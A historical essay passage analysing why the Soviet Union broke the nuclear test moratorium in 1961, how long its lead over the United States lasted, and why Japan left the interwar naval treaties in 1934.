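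The Soviet government announced the resumption on 30 August and set off the first explosion on 1 September. (The official text is dated 31 August in the copy that Zorin (1961), in *Letter from the Permanent Representative of the USSR of 14 September 1961*, sent to the United Nations.) The statement blamed several countries. It said that the United States was about to test underground, that France was already testing, and that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer was turning West Germany into a militarist state.

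The accusation against the United States had some basis, as Bundy's request in June shows, but Kennedy had not ordered any tests. France had exploded four devices in the Sahara since 1960, two of which Time called near-fizzles, and the Soviet Union had not resumed testing in response. The French tests gave Khrushchev a useful excuse and may have irritated him, but they explain little about why he resumed testing in September 1961.

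The Soviet Union announced its decision just before the leaders of two dozen non-aligned countries met in Belgrade. American intelligence agencies thought the leaders were likely to condemn any return to testing, and Moscow would do better to announce its decision before they did so than to defy them afterwards. The shock might also frighten the delegates into calling for East-West negotiations. In the last days of August, the United States and Britain were also presenting new compromises in Geneva that neutral governments would probably like, and the agencies suggested that the Soviet Union would lose less by ending the moratorium sooner.

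These arguments describe an unusual strategic window, in which a test would have the same military value in mid-September as in late August but would do the Soviet Union more diplomatic harm. They can explain a difference of days or weeks in the timing, and they assume that Khrushchev had already decided to test.

### What American intelligence concluded

The American document, Special National Intelligence Estimate 11-11-61, was a consensus view. The title pages of the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) list the CIA, the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission among the participants. Their representatives concurred on 7 September, and only the FBI abstained, because the subject was outside its work.

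The agencies believed that the Soviet Union had a growing technical need to test. They thought the most urgent need was probably missile defence, since a laboratory can hardly reproduce the conditions in which a warhead has to destroy incoming missiles. They thought the Soviet Union might also want very powerful bombs, small and light bombs, and designs that gave more yield for their weight or used less fissile material. The agencies admitted they did not yet know which of these purposes the new series served.

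The agencies were more confident about the tests' short-term effects, judging it "very unlikely" that newly developed weapons could reach Soviet forces in time to change the military balance in the next few months. So if Khrushchev expected a confrontation over Berlin that autumn, the tests could not give him better weapons for it. The agencies allowed for one exception, that the Soviet Union might want to test weapons it had stockpiled untested. But if it still followed the doctrine Sakharov described, it would have had few such weapons.

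The agencies also judged that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months as a contingency. The dates support that judgment. The first explosion came only 53 days after the Kremlin meeting, whereas Time magazine estimated that preparing a full-scale American series would take 18 months. Even a government that worked much faster and cared less about safety would probably have had to start before July.

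Khrushchev had a good reason to delay testing after these preparations began. The agencies thought he expected in the spring that the United States would soon resume testing. He could then follow without breaking his pledge, and the Americans would take the blame. By July or August it seemed that Washington had not decided to test, so he had to choose whether to go first. His remark to McCloy that an American test would "help us" strongly supports this reading, but it may not be independent evidence. McCloy would have reported the conversation to Washington, so the agencies could have taken the idea from his report.

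On the politics, they thought Western firmness over Berlin had "almost certainly" played a major role. In their account, Khrushchev had tried since midsummer to impress the West with an air show, a halt to troop reductions and a larger defence budget. When these failed, he decided in late July to resume nuclear tests as a more forceful demonstration.

The meeting of 10 July casts doubt on part of this sequence. If the earlier demonstrations began around midsummer, they had at most two or three weeks to fail before Khrushchev told the scientists his plan. He more likely intended the tests from the start as part of the same campaign. The agencies seem to have been right that Berlin mattered, but wrong to think that Khrushchev was escalating one step at a time.

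China was another possible influence. The agencies thought its leaders had almost certainly urged Moscow not to sign a test ban, which would have hindered China's efforts to build its own bomb. McCloy had suggested something similar to Khrushchev in July. Khrushchev denied any pressure, then said that in Mao Zedong's place he would build a bomb too. Chinese pressure might help explain why the Soviet Union lost interest in a treaty, but nothing connects it with the timing of the tests.

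### What Khrushchev told Nehru

On 6 September, the day before the American agencies finished their estimate, Khrushchev received the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who had come from Belgrade with an appeal for Khrushchev and Kennedy to meet. According to the Soviet minutes, *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961, Wilson Center Digital Archive), Khrushchev spoke mostly about Germany. He explained the tests only near the end, after Nehru told him that they had been a blow to world opinion.

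Khrushchev said he had no choice. By his account, the West had answered a Soviet proposal for a peace treaty with Germany with threats of war, and the imperialists had laughed at Soviet force reductions and enlarged their own forces. He said the Soviet Union could either capitulate or demonstrate its military might, a language the imperialists understood better. He told Nehru that the decision was "made under duress" and that he would have betrayed his people's trust by deciding otherwise. He said he would give up testing if the West signed a treaty on general disarmament.

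He then said that the Soviet Union had already tested three smaller weapons for use against missiles and aircraft, and would go on to test much larger ones. The American agencies were guessing at the time that missile defence was the most pressing need, so the two accounts agree on this point even though neither side had seen the other's.

When Khrushchev and Nehru met again the next day, Khrushchev offered to explain the "thought process" behind the decision, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). He argued that a test ban alone would be a "sleeping pill" for the public, because governments would go on making bombs while everyone thought the danger had passed. He also said that the Americans wanted inspection in order to spy, and that France was testing and other countries would follow. If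 the West was arming, he said, the Soviet Union should not fall behind and ought to be stronger, and stopping now would benefit the imperialists.

| Reason for testing | American agencies, 7 September | Khrushchev to McCloy, 26 July | Khrushchev to Nehru, 6–7 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons | Growing need, above all for missile defence | Inventions have accumulated | Missile-defence tests done, very large bombs to come |
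| Berlin | Major role | Western threats strengthen the case for testing | West answered a peace proposal with threats |
| Generals and laboratories | Military leaders pressing for tests | Strong pressure, resisted so far | Not given as a reason |
| American decision not to test first | Forced Moscow to choose | Still hoped that Americans would go first | Not given as a reason |
| French tests | Not discussed | France tests in America's interest | World opinion tolerates them |
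| Inspection | Not discussed as a motive | Espionage | Espionage |

Khrushchev gave different audiences different reasons for resuming testing. He told McCloy that he was holding back his own hawks, an account that suited his aim of softening the American position on Berlin. He did not mention the hawks to Nehru and presented the decision as his duty. According to Wellerstein, he wrote in his memoirs that the scientists and the military had pressed him into it. He was blunter in public. Time reported that he told a trade-union meeting in Moscow that "we would be slobbering idiots" not to test.

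Khrushchev was also careless with facts. He told Nehru on 6 September that the Soviet Union would explode several bombs of several dozen megatons, and on 7 September that the largest would be 20 megatons. He also said that an aircraft could not safely drop a 20-megaton bomb, but a Soviet bomber dropped a 50-megaton bomb in October. The minutes of his meetings are good evidence of what he wanted each visitor to believe, though he had not checked the Nehru minutes himself. His remarks are most convincing where he had nothing to gain from them, as when he admitted to McCloy that he hoped the Americans would test first.

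### Setting the explanations against the dates

The Soviet Union was ready to test because it already had designs, test sites and a list of military needs. But this backlog had been growing since 1958 and would have been larger in 1962, so it does not explain why Khrushchev acted when he did. In the terms of the decision rule, it was a standing temptation. The value of staying in the moratorium fell in the summer of 1961. While an American test seemed near, Khrushchev could wait for it and lose little. When no test came, he was losing by the delay, with no sign of getting anything in return.

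If Khrushchev had wanted to exploit a head start, he would probably have discussed how long the Americans would need to respond. He did not mention this in his conversations with McCloy and Nehru, although McCloy came close to the subject when he said that the Soviet Union might gain if it tested and the United States did not. Khrushchev's silence with McCloy proves little, because he would hardly have revealed such a calculation to an American. Still, the belief that he saw a temporary lead over the United States is an inference from what his scientists had ready, and it does not meet the requirement that leaders should have expressed it beforehand.

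Berlin fits the timing better than anything else. Before Khrushchev told the scientists on 10 July to test, he had threatened to sign a German treaty by the end of the year, and a frightening series of explosions in the autumn would be useful to a leader with that deadline. Time reported that he admitted to two visiting British politicians that he had resumed testing to shock the West into negotiating over Germany. He told Nehru that the tests were his response to Western threats of war and an American mobilisation. But on 26 July, more than two weeks after his instruction to the scientists, he had only read in the newspapers that America might mobilise.

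This makes the tests a bargaining tool, which is one of the rival explanations to the theory of windows. The tests also show some weakness in Khrushchev's position. He told McCloy that if he did not sign the treaty now, everyone would see it as a retreat under Western pressure. The West did not seem to believe his threat, and he needed something to back it up.

Khrushchev was also in a poor position to back it up with missiles. The Soviet Union had tested intercontinental missiles, but Wellerstein writes that it had scarcely any in service, and that the United States had many times more nuclear weapons, many of them close to Soviet borders. Khrushchev claimed the opposite, telling Nehru that Soviet delivery systems were to American ones as a car is to a horse and cart. He may have believed that his rockets were technically better, and the cosmonauts' flights gave him some reason to, but he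 must have known how few he had.

Very large bombs could partly make up for having few missiles. Khrushchev told McCloy that his experts thought the 100-megaton bomb would be the cheapest of all, and he told Nehru that the Soviet Union would not need many of them. Warheads for shooting down missiles would also appeal to a state that expected to face more missiles than it could fire. The kinds of weapon he talked about are therefore consistent with fear of American superiority. That fear is less helpful in explaining the timing, because the Soviet Union had been behind throughout the moratorium and was still behind in 1962, when, as Wellerstein notes, the same worry led Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. Weakness in missiles was a reason to want the tests and to advertise them in any of those years, so it does not point to a particular moment after which waiting would have become dangerous.

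The generals and laboratories wanted to test, but Khrushchev probably agreed because by July 1961 he wanted to test as well. Time believed that the generals were demanding small, refined weapons to match American ones, and the American agencies took this pressure seriously. Such pressure could be hard to resist. In 1962, according to sakharov.space, two rival Soviet laboratories had built almost identical devices, and Sakharov tried and failed to prevent the second test, which he considered pointless and harmful. But in 1961 Khrushchev had been refusing demands to test for more than two years, and nothing suggests that he had lost the power to refuse. He overruled Sakharov, his most distinguished designer, in a few angry sentences, and he could have overruled the generals and laboratories too.

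Even without the Berlin crisis, the moratorium might not have lasted much longer, because the test sites were nearly ready and Khrushchev no longer wanted a treaty. But he would have had more reason to keep waiting for the Americans to test first, rather than take the blame for ending the moratorium himself.

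## What did the Soviet Union gain before the United States answered?

The United States answered with an underground test after two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere for almost eight months. By then the Soviet Union had finished a test series that probably brought its warheads level with American ones in many respects and put them ahead in a few, though its political gains were much smaller.

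### The autumn series

The first explosion, on 1 September, was fairly small, at 16 kilotons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The Americans counted 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above one megaton (a thousand kilotons), according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) by William Ogle, a Los Alamos physicist who had worked on American tests since 1945. The official Russian list, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces, has 59 tests for the year, so American monitors probably missed some of the smaller ones.

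The largest explosions took place over Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) lists 24 atmospheric tests there between 10 September and 4 November, with a combined yield of 86.2 megatons. A single bomb produced more than half of that. The other 23 averaged about 1.6 megatons each, roughly a hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

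Some of these were tests of complete weapons. On 16 September, 18 September and 4 October, missiles fired from south-eastern Siberia carried live warheads 3,000 to 4,000 kilometres and exploded them near the islands. These tests checked the whole sequence from launch to detonation, which no laboratory could do. In late October a submarine fired two nuclear torpedoes. The second ran underwater for 11 kilometres, rose into the air and exploded above its target with a force of 16 kilotons. The navy later adopted that type of torpedo.

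Bombers dropped most of the other devices by parachute, and many of these drops presumably tested designs that had piled up since 1958. Khrushchev's claim to Nehru about missile-defence tests is harder to check. Explosions at great height would show how a nuclear blast affects incoming warheads, but the official list of all Soviet tests includes only one high-altitude explosion and four in space, so these can have made up only a small part of the 1961 series.

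### The 50-megaton bomb

The bomb of 30 October weighed 26 tons and did not fit inside its aircraft, so more than half its width hung below the fuselage. The crew released it at 10.5 kilometres, and it fell for 188 seconds before exploding about 4 kilometres above the ground. It destroyed every building in a settlement 55 kilometres away and broke windows up to 900 kilometres away.

The yield of the Tsar Bomba is uncertain. The official figure is 50 megatons, while early Russian publications gave 58, which Khalturin and colleagues prefer, but their own total for the year adds up only with the lower figure. The designers could have doubled the yield by using uranium in the bomb's final stage, but Wellerstein explains that Sakharov replaced it with lead, which greatly reduced the fallout.

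Soviet weapons scientists later disagreed about what they had achieved. Leonid Feoktistov, from the rival laboratory at Chelyabinsk, saw only an increase in weight and size in the design. Three of the bomb's designers replied that it was far from simple and could easily have failed. The bomb was more than twice as powerful as one of the same size and weight that the Soviet Union had built in 1956 but never tested. But the Soviet Union had successfully tested the design principle behind that improvement in February 1958, before the moratorium.

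A bomber carrying the 26-ton bomb would probably have struggled to reach an American city, and much smaller bombs could already destroy one. American officials publicly dismissed the test as a stunt, but Wellerstein found Kennedy administration files showing that they took it more seriously in private and may have considered building something similar. Even so, most of the bomb's value lay in frightening people, and the 16-kiloton torpedo was arguably more useful to Soviet forces.

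### Two weeks to the first American test

At the end of August, the Soviet Union announced that it would test, but two days passed before it did. On 31 August the Atomic Energy Commission told its laboratories to aim for an American test on 14 September. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied on 1 September, before the first Soviet explosion, that to his senior staff this "appears insane". He feared that the Soviet government was trying to trick the United States into testing first.

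On 3 September, after the first Soviet test, Kennedy and Macmillan offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests that produced fallout. Each side would rely on the detectors it already had, much as McCloy had suggested in July. The offer would stand until 9 September. The Soviet Union held its second and third tests on 4 and 5 September, and on the 5th Kennedy announced that the United States would resume testing underground. France, which wanted to continue its own tests, dissociated itself from the offer the same day, according to a list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *September 1961*.

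Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, asked what the Atomic Energy Commission could fire in two, four or six weeks. He worried that nobody abroad would notice a small underground test unless the United States announced it, so he also wanted one that foreign observers could feel. Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, objected that testing almost immediately would support the Soviet claim that the Americans had been preparing all along. The United States resumed testing in Nevada on 15 September. By 18 September it had conducted a second test, and the White House had said that it would not announce tests in advance or reveal all of them afterwards, according to *Two Explosions As U.S. Resumes Testing* (1961) in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper.

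The United States could move this fast because it already had somewhere to test. In August the Nevada site had about 20,000 feet (6 kilometres) of tunnels and side passages, and four vertical holes 500 feet deep. Contractors had dug some of this for research on detecting secret underground explosions, so a programme meant to help monitor a test ban also helped the country resume testing. According to Ogle, the laboratories had also kept enough experienced staff, often by giving them other work.

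They were less ready to learn from the tests. Officials had delayed buying cable for the measuring instruments, partly to keep the preparations out of the news. In mid-August they expected to get useful measurements from perhaps four shots. The commission told the laboratories that meeting the date for the first shot mattered more than collecting data from it.

### Eight months to the first atmospheric test

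During the moratorium, however, the United States had disbanded the organisation that ran its overseas tests and dismantled most of its Pacific test site. Ogle writes that the Atomic Energy Commission had convinced itself that nobody would allow more atmospheric testing.

Even so, eight months was longer than the work required. In early September a commission paper estimated that small atmospheric shots in Nevada were possible within a few weeks, and that larger ones overseas would take at least three months to prepare. But Kennedy did not order preparations for atmospheric tests until 2 November. The Office of the Historian's *November 1961* lists the Soviet programme and possible test sites among the subjects of that day's National Security Council meeting.

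The United States had difficulty finding a test site. At the end of October Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wrote to Seaborg with concerns about reopening the old site at Eniwetok, according to the Office of the Historian's *October 1961*. *Time* reported that Eniwetok and Bikini were too small and too close to inhabited islands. Early in 1962 Britain allowed the Americans to use Christmas Island, and the Pacific series began on 25 April.

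Kennedy's order came 62 days after the first Soviet explosion, and the first American atmospheric test came 174 days after the order. If he had given the order on 5 September and the work had taken just as long, the series could have started in late February. Some of the remaining delay may also have been political. Kennedy wanted one more attempt at a treaty, and he was in no hurry to announce his decision before the test facilities were ready, since that would have given critics longer to attack it.

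### How much did the Soviet Union learn?

In early August, Kennedy had asked his scientific panel on testing whether the United States should resume underground tests first if the Soviet Union was not testing secretly and would respond with tests in the atmosphere. The panel's chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, said no. So did Bradbury, who warned that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States if it alone tested in the atmosphere. John Foster of the Livermore laboratory said yes. That autumn only the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere, as Bradbury had feared, although it also took the blame for resuming tests first.

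In July, Bradbury and his colleague Carson Mark had also estimated that more testing might double the yield per pound of the larger weapons and make smaller ones somewhat more efficient. They expected substantial gains from tests at high altitude and tests of how vulnerable weapons were to nuclear explosions, but they saw no great urgency because the other side was equally ignorant.

A second panel, under the physicist Hans Bethe, met in November, December and January to study the Soviet tests. Its report, the Office of the Historian's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group*, called the tests "highly sophisticated". According to Time's fuller account, the panel found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas and had passed the United States in some. Soviet bombs now gave much more yield for their weight, and the fission triggers in Soviet hydrogen bombs were better than American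 ones. Soviet missiles could in time carry warheads far more powerful than the largest American missile warhead, which yielded less than 10 megatons.

There are reasons to be careful with this verdict. Seven of the panel's eight members came from the two American weapons laboratories, which stood to benefit from more testing. But one of them, Mark, had not been pressing for tests in July, so it would be unfair to dismiss the report as lobbying. A more serious problem is that the panel had to work from data gathered at a distance. Fallout can reveal a good deal about how a bomb was built, but the bomb's weight must largely be inferred, and the panel's judgment about yield relative to weight depended on that estimate.

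If the panel was broadly right, Sakharov was wrong to tell Khrushchev that new tests would achieve little technically. But better warheads didn't fix the shortage of missiles to carry them. Soviet designers also still had more to test, and in 1962 they carried out 35 more atmospheric tests over Novaya Zemlya, with a total yield of 132.7 megatons, about 50% more than in 1961.

American officials also disagreed about whether they had to respond in kind. The Pentagon had asked for a comprehensive test programme by 9 October. But Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, saw no critical need for atmospheric tests in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*. He cited the Panofsky panel's conclusion that testing only underground would not seriously limit weapons development, though it would make some tests harder and more expensive. On that view, the Soviet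 Union could have learned a great deal from atmospheric tests without the United States needing to conduct its own.

### The length of the lead

The Americans did not recognise the breakout until the Soviet announcement of 30 August, despite earlier hints. In the spring Tsarapkin said in Geneva that French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume testing, and in July Khrushchev told McCloy about the pressure from his scientists. But Kennedy was still preparing new proposals for Geneva in August, so he evidently did not think tests were imminent.

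| | First Soviet result | First American result | Warning time | Response time | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear test | 1 September 1961 | 15 September 1961 | 2 days | 16 days | 14 days |
| Atmospheric test | 1 September 1961 | 25 April 1962 | 2 days | 238 days | 236 days |

The choice of first sign does not affect the lead, because an earlier sign adds the same number of days to the warning time and the response time. If the United States had understood Khrushchev's remarks in July, it would have had another month of warning, but it would have shortened the lead only by using that month to prepare.

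The 14-day figure overstates the American response. The hurried underground shot, with few measurements, showed that the United States was willing to test, but it was hardly comparable to the Soviet tests over Novaya Zemlya.

The 236-day figure probably exaggerates the Soviet advantage, because American laboratories were testing underground for most of that time. The Soviet Union also finished its main series in the first 65 days and did not test in the atmosphere over Novaya Zemlya again until August 1962, more than three months after the Americans had started in the Pacific. The 236-day figure is a fair measure for experiments that were impractical underground, such as firing a missile with a live warhead. The Soviet Union fired one in September 1961, while the United States had to wait for its Pacific series, in which it tested a Polaris submarine missile.

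### Political costs and the 1963 treaty

Khrushchev had risked angering the neutral countries, but he seems to have suffered little for it. When Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told Kennedy on 5 September that the United States had been winning the propaganda battle, Kennedy answered that he had not heard of any windows broken over the Soviet decision. "The neutrals have been terrible," he said. Kennedy was plainly annoyed, and his remarks are weak evidence of what neutral governments thought. Nehru complained to Khrushchev in person the next day. But the diplomatic isolation did not last. In November the United States proposed reopening the Geneva talks, and the Soviet Union accepted on the 21st, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

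The breakout did more lasting damage to American trust. When the talks reopened on 28 November, the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, accused the Soviet Union of seeking a "unilateral advantage". His statement, in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, ruled out any American promise not to test before there was a treaty, and therefore any new moratorium without inspection. In early 1962 Kennedy asked for inspection of preparations for tests as well as the tests themselves. The breakout had given the Americans a good argument for demanding more inspectors, whom Khrushchev regarded as spies.

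The tests also did not get Khrushchev what he wanted in Berlin. By the end of 1961 he had not signed the German peace treaty he had threatened to sign, and Western troops were still in the city. The explosions added to the tension, but it is hard to find a concession they produced.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It left underground tests legal, because the three governments had never agreed on how to inspect for them. Kennedy and Macmillan had offered nearly the same terms in September 1961. The Soviet Union ignored that offer and exploded about 219 megatons over Novaya Zemlya before signing the treaty.

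Burr and Montford link the change of heart mainly to fear after the Cuban missile crisis and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963. The tests may have helped too, since a government gives up less by banning atmospheric tests once it has done the ones it most wants. There is some evidence that Soviet planners thought this way. Khalturin and colleagues describe how, during the treaty negotiations, the Soviets stopped digging tunnels on Novaya Zemlya and put nearly all their resources there into finishing the atmospheric programme. The Soviets resumed digging in August 1963, just before the signing.

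## Why did Japan leave the naval treaties?

When Japan's delegates returned from the London naval conference in June 1930, a crowd at Tokyo Station cheered them as heroes. In December 1934, senior naval officers welcomed the news that their government was about to leave the Washington treaty. By then, opponents of the limits had taken control of the navy, and the United States had started building the ships the treaties allowed it. This construction gave the Japanese navy a serious argument for leaving. But Japan was already asking for much better terms before President Roosevelt began his naval programme in 1933, so fear of the new American ships cannot fully explain the decision.

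### Two factions in one navy

The quarrel went back to the Washington conference. Officers who accepted the limits, later known as the Treaty Faction, were strongest in the Navy Ministry, which handled administration. Their opponents, the Fleet Faction, gathered around Kato Kanji and were strongest in the Navy General Staff, which planned for war.

The Fleet Faction's demand for 70 percent of American tonnage came from a rule of thumb. *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) explains that naval planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. The treaty's 60 percent ratio gave the American fleet more than that margin, and a 70 percent ratio would have given it slightly less. The rule therefore made the ten-point difference seem decisive for Japan's defense, though it was crude, since the result would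 also depend on how many ships the United States kept in the Atlantic.

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister in 1921, conceded that the demand was proper "from the standpoint of naval defense". He overruled it because he thought Japan's security also depended on money and on good relations with the United States and Britain. That December he said that only the United States could lend to Japan, and that Japan could not cope with further American naval expansion.

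Kato Tomosaburo died in 1923 and nobody of his standing replaced him, but the moderates remained dominant for several years. In 1927 Osumi Mineo, the navy vice-minister and an ally of Kato Kanji, insisted on 70 percent for smaller warships. The vice-chief of the General Staff thought 60 percent was enough, so the factions did not always match the division between the navy ministry and the General Staff. In September 1928 a naval research committee reported that most of the navy believed the Washington system had benefited Japan.

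The fight over the London treaty was much more bitter. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the General Staff, campaigned in public for 70 percent. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Prime Minister Hamaguchi answered that failure in London would set off an arms race Japan could not win. He got the emperor's instruction to conclude a treaty quickly, and Kato had to give way. The news caused a fistfight inside the Japanese delegation. Hamaguchi then needed the emperor's help again to get the treaty past the Privy Council, the emperor's advisory body. A gunman shot Hamaguchi six weeks after he succeeded, and he died months later.

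### How the moderates lost the navy

Hamaguchi's government had linked naval limits to sound public finance. Oh cites figures showing that armaments fell from 47.8 percent of Japanese government spending in 1920 to 28.4 percent in 1930, the year Hamaguchi put Japan back on the gold standard. The slump of 1930 and 1931 discredited this programme and the politicians behind it.

In September 1931 the Japanese army invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and Japan later left the League of Nations over the affair. The invasion made Western governments take the possibility of war in Asia more seriously. Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) describes how it led the British cabinet in March 1932 to drop its standing assumption that Britain would fight no major war for ten years. In 1933, ministers decided to finish the defences of the Singapore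 naval base in half the planned time. The invasion was therefore one reason Japan's navy faced better-prepared rivals.

On 15 May 1932, young naval officers and army cadets murdered Prime Minister Inukai. The courts gave the officers light sentences, and much of the public saw them as heroes. The murder strengthened the Fleet Faction within the navy. Takahashi Sankichi, the vice-chief of the General Staff and a confidant of Kato Kanji, argued that the navy had to placate its angry young men, and he used this argument to take powers from the ministry for the General Staff. According to Hall, new regulations gave the chief of staff full responsibility for the size and composition of the fleet, which prevented the cabinet from overruling the navy on either.

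Osumi, now navy minister, completed the takeover in 1933 and 1934 by forcing senior officers who had supported the London treaty into early retirement. Few of the navy's remaining leaders would argue for the limits, and civilian politicians who wanted to keep the limits could no longer find admirals to back them the way Hamaguchi had in 1930.

The navy's demands grew over the same period. At the Geneva disarmament conference in 1932, Japan proposed a ratio of 11 to 8 in battleships (73 percent of the American figure), 12 to 10 in heavy cruisers (83 percent) and equality in everything else. A year later, Kato Kanji wrote in the press that equality of armaments was the right of every independent nation. Another admiral told the American naval attaché that Japan would demand parity at the next conference and go home if it was refused. On 27 January 1934, Osumi told the Diet, Japan's parliament,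 that he considered parity necessary for defence and that Japan would demand new ratios within a year, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Japan's Naval Ambition* (1934).

### The navy's arithmetic

The treaty ratio was a ratio between the two countries' tonnage limits, not their actual fleets. Congress had not paid for the ships that the London treaty allowed, while Japan had built nearly everything it was allowed. According to Hall, at the end of 1933 Japan was 600 tons below its London limit and the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. Hall concludes that Japan had reached effective parity by using its allowance.

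The London ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines show how that was possible. If both of Hall's figures refer to those classes, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ceilings | 526,200 | 367,050 | 70% |
| Implied strength, end of 1933 | 368,920 | 366,450 | 99% |
| If the United States filled half its gap | 447,560 | 367,050 | 82% |
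| If the United States filled all of it | 526,200 | 367,050 | 70% |

Counts like these depend on which old ships and ships still under construction are included. The table also leaves out capital ships, of which the United States had fifteen and Japan had nine. But it shows why the Japanese navy was worried, since its relative strength in these classes could fall by almost a third without Japan losing a ship or the United States breaking any rule.

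Roosevelt had already begun to close the gap in July 1933, when he used money from a public-works law to fund 32 warships. He presented them as a way to create jobs, but he also knew they would strengthen his position in naval negotiations. Four were 10,000-ton light cruisers, larger than Japan's 8,500-ton equivalents, and British naval planners expected Japan to feel obliged to respond.

The Vinson–Trammell Act followed in March 1934 and authorised 102 more vessels and 1,184 naval aircraft over seven years, enough to bring the American navy up to its treaty limits by 1942. The act did not provide the money, so later Congresses could have slowed or stopped the work. But a Japanese planner could hardly count on that after the bill had passed so quickly and with the president's support.

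Japan had ordered ships in 1933 to offset the first American batch. That July the naval staff was planning two cruisers, two aircraft carriers, 14 destroyers of 1,400 tons and six submarines, according to The Press' *Japan's Navy* (1933). These used up all but 600 tons of Japan's remaining allowance, less than half of what another destroyer would need, so Japan could not match any further American ships until it left the treaties.

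American officials made the programme look more threatening than necessary. Claude Swanson, the navy secretary, said the American fleet had to be second to none and strong enough to protect every overseas possession. Japanese nationalists pointed out that a fleet able to defend the Philippines could also attack Japan.

Japanese naval officers were soon talking of a coming emergency that they called "The 1935 Crisis", according to TIME's *Navies on the Mat*. The next naval conference was due in 1935, and the treaties could end in 1936, when Japan's share of heavy cruisers could also start to fall. The Press Association's *The Japanese Navy* reported that on 9 May 1934 Osumi told Japan's provincial governors that the powers were arming, especially in the Far East. He said Japan must therefore "grasp the opportunity to free ourselves of the restrictions of naval treaties".

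This reasoning has an obvious gap, because leaving the treaties could make Japan's position worse. Even if the United States built every ship the treaties allowed, Japan would still have the ratio it had accepted in 1930. Without the treaties, the United States could keep building and Japan's ratio could keep falling. An American admiral had warned the Japanese in 1927 that in an arms race they would face America's "unlimited wealth", and Hamaguchi had made much the same point in 1930. Leaving would help Japan only if the United States chose not to spend that wealth on ships, or if Japan found a way to make America's larger number of ships matter less.

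### Ships too big for Panama

The navy responded by building battleships that no American ship could match one against one. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) traces the design of the Yamato, the most powerful gun-armed warship ever built, to the very early 1930s and the aftermath of the London treaty. If that is right, the idea predated Roosevelt's building programme. The Washington treaty banned Japan from building such a ship before 1937, but not from designing one.

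The plan relied on the size limit of the Panama Canal. The United States had coasts on two oceans and moved its fleet between them through the canal, so its battleships had to fit the locks. Warrior Maven reports that the Japanese navy believed the Americans would never build ships too large for the canal, and calculated the maximum at about 60,000 tons. That would also limit the size of an American ship's guns.

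American experts thought the limit was even tighter. In 1938 *Strong Cruisers*, a newspaper report from Washington, put it at 38,000 to 40,000 tons. That estimate was for ships that could pass easily and safely, while the Japanese figure was for the largest ship that could get through at all, so the two may not conflict. The Japanese were right that the canal restrained American designers, but the United States chose to accept that restraint. It could have built wider ships and kept them in one ocean, sent them round South America, or enlarged the locks.

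This reasoning produced a limit in tons, not an estimate of how many months Japan's lead would last. Japan would keep its lead until the Americans decided to ignore the canal's size limit and then designed and built a ship of similar size. Construction alone would probably take about three years, judging by the Washington treaty's replacement rules. Secrecy would lengthen the lead if it kept the Americans from knowing what they had to match.

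But a few very large ships could not be in several places at once, and the United States could send two or three ordinary battleships against each of them. The ships would also take years to build after the treaties lapsed. Until then, neither Japan nor the United States would have gained much from being free of the limits.

Rumours of the plan reached the West before any ship existed. In February 1936, United Press Association's *Secret Building* repeated a report from London that Japan was preparing surprise construction for the day the Washington treaty ended. British officials apparently doubted that Japan had the money for anything gigantic.

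### Notice and walkout

By the summer of 1934 the three powers had little left to negotiate. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, told the British in April that the United States would reject any increase in Japan's ratio. Stanley Hornbeck, who ran Far Eastern affairs at the State Department, thought his government could view the cancellation of the conference "with equanimity". Britain wanted changes of its own, including smaller battleships and a force of seventy cruisers, and hoped to take a middle position between the United States and Japan.

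In September the Japanese foreign minister, Hirota, told an American diplomat that the Washington treaty should be allowed to expire. According to the diplomat's telegram, *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*, Hirota said Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy as large as the British or American one. He also hoped for an agreement to make future capital ships smaller. Either he did not know what the navy's designers were planning or he was not being frank.

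Preliminary talks opened in London that autumn, and Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single maximum tonnage for all three navies. Ambassador Matsudaira, who had negotiated the cruiser compromise of 1930, said the Japanese public would see a promise to stay below the shared maximum as the old ratio in disguise. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who led the negotiations, feared that nationalists would assassinate him at home if he made concessions, according to Warrior Maven, and the murders of 1932 made that fear reasonable.

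Japan also tried to share the blame by asking the other signatories to give notice jointly with it, but they all refused. On 19 December the Privy Council approved a Japanese notice, and the navy joyfully radioed the news to its squadrons and bases, the United Press Association reported.

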